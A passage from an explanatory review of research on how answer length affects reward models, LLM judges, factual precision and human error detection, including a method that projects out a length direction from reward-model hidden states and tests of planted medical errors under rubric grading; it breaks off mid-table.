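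Researchers had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempt each problem 100 times, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so neither had much advantage in length. The researchers then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length, keeping the final answer the same. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

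Each reward model scored all three solutions. The test measured how often it scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise correct version and then with the verbose one. A reward model that scored only for correctness would do equally well on both, and one that scored at random would be right 50% of the time. In the table, "length removed" refers to a correction explained in the next part.

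| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Concise, length removed | Verbose, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023 favors longer answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two were about equally long, but it picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer. Its accuracy on those pairs came entirely from the difference in length. If the researchers had padded the incorrect solutions instead, the model would presumably have chosen those.

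The four newer models have the opposite problem. They did fairly well when the correct solution was concise, but their accuracy dropped by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when it was verbose. The reward model from the Allen Institute for AI had the largest drop. It preferred the wrong answer in 19% of cases when the right one was concise and in 44% when it was verbose.

Fein and colleagues think the developers of the newer models overcorrected. The developers had curated the training datasets to remove any preference for verbose answers, which may have taught the models to penalize verbosity. This explanation is plausible, but Fein and colleagues didn't test it by training reward models with and without the curation. Three of the four models also come from the same developer and the same training process, so the four results are not independent.

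Another possible explanation is that the verbose solutions may have been less clear. They came from a small language model instructed to add explanation and context, and such a model can easily explain a step confusingly or make the result hard to find. Giving a rambling solution a lower score would then be reasonable, although ranking it below an incorrect one would still be wrong.

The penalty also seems to appear only when answers are very long. Fein and colleagues had another small model write 64 solutions to each of 807 problems, without asking for any particular length, and measured the correlation between length and score within each problem. The correlation was +0.297 for DeBERTa but between −0.024 and +0.030 for the newer models. On a set of general requests, it was slightly positive for the three Skywork models (+0.065 to +0.134) and slightly negative for the Allen Institute's model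 (−0.061). So a reward model can penalise a stretched-out solution to a mathematics problem and still give slightly higher scores to longer answers to general requests.

### Removing length from a reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model encodes a prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its final layer turns that list into a score. The list is like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If longer answers consistently push the arrow in a particular direction, researchers can find that direction and remove it before the final layer computes the score.

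The researchers first gave the reward model a verbose correct solution and a concise correct solution to each of several hundred problems, and recorded the hidden state for each solution. Since both solutions to a problem are correct, verbosity should be the main difference between them.

Next, they averaged the hidden states of the verbose solutions and subtracted the average for the concise ones. Scaling the result to a length of 1 gives the length direction, p, which points from concise to verbose.

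For any new answer with hidden state h, they then measured how far h extends along p and subtracted exactly that much:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The final layer is unchanged, but it computes the score from h′ instead of h, so it no longer receives any information along p.

In a made-up example, each hidden state h has two numbers, p is (0.6, 0.8), and the final layer computes the score as the first number plus half the second. A concise answer has hidden state (5, 0) and scores 5. A verbose version of the same answer is shifted by two units along p, to (6.2, 1.6), and scores 7. For the concise answer, p · h is 3, and subtracting 3 times p leaves (3.2, −2.4). For the verbose one, p · h is 5, and subtracting 5 times p also leaves (3.2, −2.4), so both now score 2. The method works equally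 well when moving along p lowers the score, so it can correct both the newer models and DeBERTa.

The results on the mathematics problems were mostly good. The Allen Institute's model rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on the verbose solutions, and the two Skywork-Qwen models recovered most of what they had lost, with almost no change on the concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B improved only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to about 46% on both kinds of solution. This is close to the 50% expected of a model that can't tell right from wrong, and its earlier score of 83.7% had not reflected an ability to do so.

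The method assumes that a single direction captures length, which isn't always true. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose solutions from concise ones using only the hidden states, then removed the direction it relied on. Before the removal, the classifier was almost perfect for the four newer models. Afterwards, it was little better than chance for the Allen Institute's model, but for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it still ranked a verbose solution above a concise one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the smallest model, seems to store length in several directions.

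The direction p can capture more than length. It comes from comparing original solutions with a small model's verbose rewrites, so it would include anything else the rewrites have in common, such as a chatty tone or muddled steps. Removing p would then also remove the effect of those features on the reward model's scores.

Fein and colleagues looked for such side effects on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks better answers above worse ones. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They considered any loss under five points acceptable, which is generous because about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for the Allen Institute's model.

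They also tested the corrected reward models in a setting closer to real use, where the reward model picks the best of 64 solutions to a problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, as expected, since their scores depended little on length in ordinary solutions.

For general requests, the researchers built a new direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. In an automatic comparison that adjusts for length, the answers chosen by the corrected reward model beat those chosen by the original for four of the five models. The correction made the Allen Institute's model choose worse answers, which won only 46.2% of the time. Long and short answers to a general request usually differ in substance, so removing the direction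 that separates them probably removes some of that substance too.

### Whether the bias has shrunk

The evidence suggests that length bias in LLM judges depends on the model and the instructions. Zheng and colleagues' figures can be put roughly on Soumik's scale. Their weakest judges chose the padded answer 21 times out of 23, which gives a score between +0.83 and +0.91. GPT-4 chose it twice, which gives at most +0.09. By this measure, GPT-4 was less biased in 2023 than Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro were two years later, although the weakest judges have improved a great deal. The comparison is rough because the two studies padded their answers differently, and neither Soumik nor Norman and colleagues repeated the 2023 test on newer judges.

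The evidence for a general decline is mostly the 21 near-zero correlations, which need checking before anyone relies on them. They are also the only evidence here on judges from 2026. Soumik ran his experiments between April and June 2025, so the models he tested were a year old when the revised paper appeared.

Four newer reward models reversed the usual length bias on school mathematics problems, penalising very long solutions while staying close to neutral on ordinary ones. Developers who use these models to train a language model would need to test the particular reward model on the kind of prompt they have in mind before assuming that the language model will learn to write more or less.

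Language models wrote all the padding in these tests, and people ramble in other ways. Nobody gave the padded pairs to human judges, so it isn't clear whether people would share Llama and Gemini's preference for the filler. Soumik's check with two people covered only formatting.

The most important limitation of all these tests is that the added text was meant to be harmless. The researchers tried to keep the facts fixed because that is the only way to isolate length. A judge that passes every padding test could still reward the long paracetamol answer if it failed to detect the two-hour gap between doses.

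## Whether longer answers contain more errors

Outside padding tests, longer answers usually contain more claims, so they tend to contain more false ones even if each claim is just as reliable. Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, may or may not fall.

Suppose a 100-word answer makes 12 claims and a 500-word answer makes 60.

| | False claims in 100 words | False claims in 500 words |
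|---|---|---|
| Precision stays at 94.5% | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision falls from 94.5% to 90.5% | 0.7 | 5.7 |

The extra claims alone add 2.6 errors, and the lower precision adds another 2.4. Even at constant precision, if errors occur independently, the short answer has about a 51% chance of being entirely correct and the long one about a 3% chance. But the long answer in the second row also contains 43 more true claims than the short one, so a reader who wants detail might reasonably accept the five additional errors, at least if she can spot them.

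### Precision at five lengths

The claim counts in that example are invented, but the percentages were measured. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked a 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They asked for each text at five lengths, from about 100 to 500 words, and changed nothing else.

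They built an automatic checker to grade the answers. A language model splits each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Another model compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, the checker rewrites it to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and runs a Google search. If the top five results don't support it, the fact counts as an error. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts, and the checker agreed with the majority on 89.3% of them. An older method that relies on a single Wikipedia page agreed on only 70.0%, mainly because the page often left out true facts.

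Precision, the share of claims that were supported, fell as the answers got longer. In the biographies it was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These drops are small, but the share of unsupported claims in the biographies rose by almost three quarters, from 5.5% to 9.5%.

The checker disagreed with people on about 11% of facts, which is more than the share of errors it found at any length. The decline is still informative if the checker's mistakes are equally common in short and long answers, but they may not be. Longer answers probably contain more obscure details, and a true but obscure detail is easy to miss on one Wikipedia page and in five search results. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that errors in long answers more often come from a lack of supporting evidence than from a direct contradiction. Some of the measured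 decline may therefore come from true claims that the checker couldn't confirm.

### Why the added claims are less reliable

Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three possible causes. One was that early errors lead to later ones. They marked each fact 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, and then calculated the autocorrelation

r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

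where x_t is the mark for fact number t and m is the average mark in that answer. If r(k) is zero, an error does not make an error k facts later any more likely. The value was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

They also changed details in the first sentence of a biography, such as the date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from either the original or the altered sentence. Precision in the rest of the biography was 90.8% after the original sentence and 91.2% after the altered one. However, a wrong date of birth has little effect on the rest of a biography, and a false claim about someone's profession might lead to more errors.

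Another possible cause was that models become less accurate as they write more. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words about a person's early life, then 200 words about their career. Precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% after a short first section to 92.3% after a long one.

Only one explanation held up, which was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two topics, combining requests so that each topic received the same number of words overall. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, for instance, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. So writing at length on one topic lowered precision more than total length did. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not observe what GPT-4o knew.

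Models that rewrite doctors' messages show a similar pattern. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), several models edited physicians' replies to make them more empathetic. After editing, replies under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts as the originals, while replies over 600 characters gained almost none. Precision was 12 to 23 points lower on the short replies than on the long ones for every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also added facts to short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95%, so expanding a text doesn't have to make it less accurate.

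ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found stronger signs that errors spread. They asked 16 small open models 3,000 factual questions, first one at a time and then in groups of five on the same topic. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered one question at a time. In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Part of this fall could come from the questions themselves, if the model that drafted them tended to put a topic's best-known fact first.

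Accuracy also fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, which ul Islam and colleagues interpret as errors compounding. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, and a run of wrong answers may just mean the topic was obscure. The autocorrelation that Zhao and colleagues used removes most of this effect by subtracting each answer's error rate. They also planted errors, which tests cause and effect more directly. Small models could still be more prone to compounding errors than GPT-4o, as the autocorrelation between neighbouring facts was higher for Llama 3.1 8B (0.18).

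### Long answers to short questions

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were one to three tokens long and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o exceeded the limit in 29% of its answers, and Llama 3 70B, the most concise model, did so in 14%. For example, one reply to a question about the size of a dataset was that it was very large, when the correct answer was 3,029.

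Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that it contained. Recall favours longer answers, which have more chances to include the right words, but verbose answers still scored about 12 points lower on average. The researchers call this wordiness verbosity compensation and compare it to a person hesitating. They estimated the models' uncertainty from word probabilities or from the variation between repeated answers, and found that it rose with answer length. When no informative word is clearly the most likely first word, a model may start by repeating the question and then need more words to finish the sentence.

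*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar pattern for short factual questions, where wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones. Ranking answers from longest to shortest placed a random wrong answer above a random correct one 67% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Mistral 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Semantic entropy, a specialised method that compares the meanings of repeated answers, scored 77% and 73%. The results may overstate how well length predicts errors, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, and a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date.

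Longer solutions to mathematics problems are also more often wrong. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found this across six sets of problems, especially in solutions of more than 10,000 tokens, and even among solutions that the models had finished. But the sets ranged from fairly routine problems to competition questions, and harder problems take more steps and lead to more mistakes. A long solution may therefore be wrong because the problem is hard rather than because of its length.

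### When brevity costs accuracy

Length itself does not seem to cause the errors in longer answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the maximum length of a solution reduced accuracy, because models stopped before they had finished. Writing out the steps helps because a model can use each intermediate result in the next step.

Cutting a solution off is different from training a model to work more briefly. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested two models whose developers had trained them to prefer shorter solutions. The two models scored 24.4% and 27.7% on a competition set from 2024, against 28.7% for the model they were built from. On an easier set they scored 86.6% and 84.7%, against 84.9%. Most of these differences are within the normal variation between runs. A short final answer also doesn't rule out long reasoning, because a model can do its working before it replies.

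Asking for brevity can make models less accurate when the question is misleading. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models on questions drawn partly from satirical websites and misleading forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. One model answered that Italy would, under a confidential agreement that the model had made up. When asked for a brief answer, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

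Le Jeune and colleagues work at Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems and so benefits from finding faults in them. Their colleague Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that rebutting a false claim takes more words than going along with it. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and a model could correct many false premises in one sentence. The answer about the invented Italian agreement was long and detailed, so room to write doesn't guarantee a correction. The mathematics results come from academic researchers, but they only show that models need room to calculate, so they don't independently confirm that brevity makes models accept false premises.

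The effect of asking for brevity probably also depends on how closely the model follows the request. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction cut the median answer of large models by 60%, from 197 to 78 tokens, but small models' answers by only 15%. As the title indicates, such constraints can change which models perform best, so a ranking based on unrestricted answers may not hold for short ones.

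### When extra length is a warning sign

When a question has one short answer, unrequested elaboration is a mild warning sign that the model may be unsure, though many long answers to such questions are correct. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found this pattern in systems that answer from retrieved documents. On SQuAD v2, whose answers are short phrases from a passage, longer answers were clearly less likely to stick to the documents (correlation −0.56). On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the correlation was about −0.25 and not statistically significant.

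In the same paper, concise answers looked more faithful to the documents than verbose ones, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for length. They concluded that the concise answers had looked better because they contained fewer claims to check, and that the verbose answers made more supported claims for their length. With only 50 answers per condition, this is weak evidence that verbose answers are better, but it is a good reason not to treat a higher error count as proof of lower reliability.

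The number of errors in a biography or overview depends less on its word count than on how much there is to say about the subject. Five hundred words on a famous scientist may all be accurate, while 400 words on a minor actor's childhood probably include guesses. *Beyond Precision* finds that longer answers tend to cover more of the relevant facts but with lower precision, and concludes that length is neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality. When a question contains a false assumption, a short answer that accepts it is less trustworthy than a longer one that explains the mistake. In mathematics, differences in length between solutions to different problems mostly reflect how hard the problems are.

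Precision also treats every claim as equally important. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that when an answer's key information was wrong, its measured precision started low and rose as the answer added correct side details. If the long paracetamol answer makes 40 claims and only the two-hour gap between doses is false, its precision is 97.5%.

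## Whether errors in longer answers are caught less often

A reader who misses the two-hour gap between doses in the long paracetamol answer may take a dangerous dose, while one who spots it can reject the answer and loses a minute or two of reading. Researchers test whether length makes such mistakes harder to spot by comparing error detection rates for answers of different lengths.

A good test of error detection includes correct answers and counts how often the checker rejects them, because the detection rate alone doesn't show whether the checker can tell wrong answers from correct ones. Someone who marks every answer as wrong catches every error, and someone who rejects 30% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones does no better than chance.

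### Professionals checking short explanations

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning problems, already answered by GPT-5, to 24 professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and technology. The problems came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess job applicants.

Participants judged whether GPT-5's responses to 15 problems were correct, and didn't have to solve the problems themselves. GPT-5 worked through each problem step by step and finished with a yes or a no. For seven of the problems, the researchers put a wrong conclusion at the end and left the reasoning intact. One problem gives the statement that free speech is an important right, and that a country which dictates opinions by law can't be called a democracy. The question is whether this statement assumes that free speech hasn't always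 been an important part of democracy. The correct answer is no, because nothing in the statement is about history.

The responses ran from 42 to 150 words. Friedman and colleagues sorted them into thirds by length and used a logistic regression to estimate how often people judged each group correctly.

| Length of response | Wrong responses caught | 95% interval | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
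| Short | 24.5% | 12.7% to 42.2% | 28.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% | 36.2% to 71.3% | 18.9% |
| Long | 30.7% | 16.9% to 49.1% | 20.5% |

Participants detected errors best in medium-length responses and poorly in short and long ones. They rejected wrong medium-length responses 35 percentage points more often than correct ones, compared with 10 points for long responses. They rejected wrong short responses slightly less often than correct ones, so their judgments did not help identify errors.

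Friedman and colleagues predicted that medium responses would do best, partly because an earlier experiment on AI-assisted note-taking found that moderate help led to better test results than heavy help. They suggest that a medium response gives readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

The evidence for that is weak. There were only seven wrong responses, an average of two or three at each of the three lengths. Errors in the medium responses may have been caught more often because they happened to be easy to see. GPT-5 also decided how much to write about each problem, so the longer responses may simply be to harder problems. The regression gives each problem its own baseline difficulty, but with so few problems it can't reliably separate difficulty from length.

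The intervals are also wide. Judging by their widths, if length made no difference, a gap as large as the one between short and medium responses would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as the gap between medium and long responses about 7% of the time. The difference between short and long responses could easily be due to chance.

The kind of error also limits what the experiment can show. Every planted mistake was in the conclusion and contradicted the reasoning above it, so a careful reader could catch it without knowing the subject. Some participants did, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end", but people often trusted the conclusion without checking it against the steps. A reader couldn't catch a wrong interval between doses this way, because it contradicts nothing else on the page.

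Even the longest response, at 150 words, was shorter than the average answer on Arena in early 2024. Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting the length of AI responses unless the user asks for more detail. Their results don't support this very well, since short responses did at least as badly as long ones. They also propose a better test, which would present the same information in 50, 100 and 150 words.

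### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested how changing the length of an explanation affects readers' confidence in an answer. Participants saw answers from models such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 with explanations of different lengths, and rated how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

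Readers did respond sensibly to expressed uncertainty. Explanations that included "I am not sure" produced the least confidence, followed by those with "I am somewhat sure" and then confident ones. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, although length gave them no reason to be more confident.

Suppose a reader rates her confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and rejects any answer below 50. Her ratings average 55 for wrong answers and 65 for correct ones, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. She rejects 37% of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. If longer explanations add 10 points to every rating, she rejects only 16% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. She can still tell the two apart as well as before, because the averages are still 10 points apart, but she misses many more errors.

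The same shift could change a pairwise preference. When both answers are short, this reader scores the correct one 10 points higher on average. If the wrong answer is long and the correct one is short, the wrong answer's extra 10 points cancel that difference, and she is equally likely to choose either.

If this account is right, people should catch fewer errors in long explanations than in short ones. Friedman and colleagues' participants caught slightly more in the long ones, but the difference was too small to mean much. They did, however, reject fewer correct responses when the responses were long. The smaller of the two experiments is so imprecise that its results are compatible with the larger one's. The confidence experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but a finding about readers probably goes out of date more slowly than one about models.

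Adding an explanation also makes an answer longer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect AI answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the answer came with sources.

The inconsistency result is hard to reconcile with Friedman and colleagues' low detection rates, since their wrong responses all contained an inconsistency. Perhaps an inconsistency helps only readers who notice it, and a single changed word at the end is easy to overlook. The result on sources is more useful to developers, because adding sources lengthens an answer but may help people catch mistakes. Added length can therefore help or harm readers, depending on what is added.

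### Wordy and dense answers

Early chatbot answers were often both wordy and wrong. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) examined 517 ChatGPT answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help one another. Of these answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary information, so at least 29% must have had both faults.

The most common errors were conceptual, meaning that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. A user who asked how to use public and private access modifiers in C++ received an explanation of the benefits of encapsulation, a related idea. Every sentence in such an answer could be true, so a reader would have to compare it with the question to see the problem, and someone asking for help would find that hard. ChatGPT also used functions that did not exist, which a reader could discover only by looking them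 up or running the code.

ChatGPT's answers were modestly longer than the human answers on average, at 266 tokens against 214. But the human answers varied far more in length, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens against 88. People wrote one line for some questions and several pages for others, while ChatGPT wrote a few paragraphs for nearly everything. The length of a person's answer may reflect the effort behind it or the difficulty of the question. The length of ChatGPT's answers was a much weaker signal of either.

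These figures describe a chatbot from 2023, and they count flaws in the text rather than flaws that readers missed. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several anonymous models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also tended to mix up criteria such as correctness and relevance, so a separate accuracy score may partly reflect how polished the answer looked.

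Density is not the same as length, and Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds. The evaluators may also have grown tired, or more used to the models. The researchers' account fits the hurried rater with the queue of paracetamol answers, but we can't tell from it how much of her trouble would come from the length of the answers.

### Automatic judges and the position of an error

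Language models used as checkers missed many errors even in short answers. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, collected 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and experts marked each one as right or wrong. The answers averaged between 75 and 168 tokens, depending on the model and the task. Twelve language models then tried to find the wrong ones. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest at the time, caught very few of them, and all twelve did much worse than people.

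The human experts had more time than most raters. Fourteen of them spent 90 hours on the annotations, or about six minutes per answer if that is their combined total. Kamoi and colleagues also tried combining several models' verdicts and giving the models evaluation steps, but neither helped. These results apply to models from early 2024. The answers were already short, so length can't have been the main reason for the models' failures.

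*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length by planting errors at different places in answers of different lengths. Gemini 2.5 wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, ranging from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two copies of each answer. They inserted a false claim or a piece of harmful content into the first, and a similar but accurate or harmless passage at the same place in the second. A checker passed if it preferred the second copy.

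Both copies grew by about the same amount, so a checker would gain nothing by favouring long or short text, and a clumsy insertion would affect both copies alike.

The number of insertions rose with length, at one for every 1,000 tokens. An 8,000-token answer was probably used in eight separate tests with one error each, rather than in one test with eight errors. One error per pair would make 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairs for each prompt, or 7,200 pairs across 100 prompts and two kinds of error, which is the number Huang and colleagues report. In the longest answers, then, the checker probably had to find one bad passage in about 6,000 words.

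They tested two checkers, and the effect of length depended on which one they used.

| Checker | As answers got longer | Where errors were easiest to catch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as an LLM judge | Accuracy was fairly high at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally fell after that | At the beginning or the end, with the middle worst |
| Skywork reward model | Accuracy changed much less | Towards the end |

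GPT-4o's weakness in the middle of a text matches the "lost in the middle" effect found earlier in how language models use long documents. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reward model's results come from its training. Reward models learn from pairs that begin with the same prompt and differ only later, so they may learn to give the later text more weight. This is plausible, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

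If the position effect carries over to ordinary use, a developer would need more than one detection rate per answer length to describe a checker. A reward model could lower an answer's score more for a wrong dose in the last paragraph than for the same error in the middle. Training a language model on those scores would then do less to reduce errors early in its answers.

Better checkers than these two were available. The main part of the benchmark tests whether a checker can pick the best of several long answers. GPT-4o scored 60.9% on it, the lowest of the 22 models listed, while GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%. Newer judges may also lose less accuracy as answers get longer, but the planted-error test didn't include them.

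There is some evidence that some models judge long answers better than others. When models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, with solutions averaging about 6,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 90.2% of the time, GPT-4o 73.1%, and most reward models about 70%. But a judge can choose correctly without finding the faulty step, by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. It can't check a drug dose that way unless it already knows the correct dose.

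Huang and colleagues also trained new checkers on pairs of different lengths. LLM judges trained on longer texts were more accurate on long answers, while classifier-style reward models performed about the same whatever the length of their training texts. LLM judges' trouble with length may therefore come partly from their training rather than a fixed limit.

### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

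A rubric should make checking more systematic, because the grader works through a list instead of relying on an overall impression. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*, using answers to three sets of medical questions that come with rubrics. The best known is HealthBench, for which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation that adds points for desirable content and deducts them for undesirable content.

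OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and another model added one error to each answer. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented evidence and failures to send a patient to hospital. Software checked that each edit was small. A dosage error, for example, could replace at most six tokens, or about 1% of a typical o3 answer. An LLM judge confirmed that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care.

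Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then looked at 117 of the edited answers, two reviewers per answer. They said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment in 80.3% of all reviews and in every review of a dosage error. They saw the two versions side by side with the changed passage highlighted, so their reviews show that the errors mattered but not whether a clinician would have noticed them.

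For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 graded the answers, receiving one criterion at a time and deciding whether the answer met it. It was asked to look for mistakes only when a criterion called for accuracy. An error counted as caught if the original answer scored higher than the edited copy.

| Question set | Original scored higher | Same score | Copy with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
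| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The most common result on all three sets was no change in score. Even the 31.1% on HealthBench is probably an overestimate of how often the rubrics caught the error. The copy with the error scored higher in 11.2% of pairs, which suggests that the grader's verdicts on individual criteria are somewhat noisy, and this noise must also have produced some of the apparent catches.

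Detection depended heavily on the type of error. On HealthBench, the original scored higher for 72.8% of the answers that wrongly told a patient to wait and 60.5% of those that recommended the wrong treatment. Dosage errors were among those the rubrics were worst at catching, with the original scoring higher for only 19.9%. This category includes wrong timing, such as the two-hour gap in the paracetamol answer, which the reviewers unanimously considered serious.

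Farrow and colleagues argue that the main problem is coverage. A physician writing a rubric can anticipate that a patient with chest pain needs urgent care and include a criterion for it, but she can't anticipate every number a model might get wrong. The results for HealthBench Professional fit this explanation. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench, and it had by far the highest share of unchanged scores.

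Other graders caught somewhat more errors than GPT-4.1, so coverage doesn't fully explain the misses. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 caught 30.8% of the errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 39.8% and GLM 5.2 caught 40.9%. But GLM 5.2 also scored the flawed copy higher in 17.2% of pairs, nearly twice GPT-4.1's rate.

In a test on a subset of HealthBench, the grader caught some errors far more often when the researchers wrote a criterion for each error type. It caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, compared with 18.8% under the original rubrics, and 86.4% of the needless advice to seek urgent care, compared with 46.6%. It caught 61.8% of wrong treatments, about the same as under the original rubrics, which already caught them fairly often. However, the grader also flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended.

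An automatic fact-checker that split answers into claims and searched for evidence showed the same trade-off. Farrow and colleagues ran it on 380 pairs whose two versions had the same rubric score. It selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the answers and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it detected about 78% of the planted errors. But it also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real errors by o3, though nobody checked how many.

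### Does length explain which medical errors go unnoticed?

Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench test with answers from two other models to see whether their results depended on which model wrote the answers. They found that the models whose errors were hardest to catch also wrote the longest answers.

| Answer model | Median length | Errors caught | HealthBench score before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
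| o3 | 492 tokens | 30.8% | 0.607 |
| Kimi K3 | 266 tokens | 38.8% | 0.534 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 204 tokens | 46.7% | 0.185 |

Across all the pairs, the Spearman correlation between an answer's length and whether the rubric caught its error was −0.164. Spearman correlations compare rankings and use the same scale as Pearson correlations, so this is a weak tendency for errors in longer answers to be caught less often. The tendency is very unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the variation in what the rubrics caught is unrelated to length.

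The correlation can't show that length was the cause, because the three models differ in more than length. o3 wrote the longest and best answers, while OpenBioLLM wrote the shortest and by far the worst. Some of the −0.164 correlation may reflect that difference in quality.

The researchers therefore fitted two regressions, one using only which model wrote the answer and one that added the logarithm of the answer's length. Adding length shrank the coefficient for o3 from −0.526 to −0.332 and the one for OpenBioLLM from 0.306 to 0.174. They estimate that length accounts for roughly 35% to 43% of the gap between the models and say the rest is unexplained. The part attributed to length could itself reflect something correlated with length, such as the number of topics an answer covers.

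A grader using a fixed rubric could catch a smaller share of the errors in a longer answer, because the rubric covers a smaller share of its claims. Suppose the rubric covers ten facts. If an answer makes 20 claims and ten of them correspond to those facts, a randomly placed error has a 50% chance of landing on a claim the grader will check. If the answer makes 50 claims with the same ten matches, the chance drops to 20%. A long answer may also repeat its advice, so it can still meet a criterion when one statement of the advice contains an error.

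If that is right, the grader misses errors in long answers, such as the wrong dose, because its criteria don't lead it to check for them. It isn't skimming as a tired reader would, so more time wouldn't help, but more relevant criteria might.

### How far people and automatic checkers agree

People and automatic checkers both miss a large share of planted errors, and neither gets reliably better as answers grow longer. The results are otherwise hard to combine because the tests used answers of very different lengths.

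| Checker | Length of the answers | How detection changed with length |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 42 to 150 words | Best in the middle |
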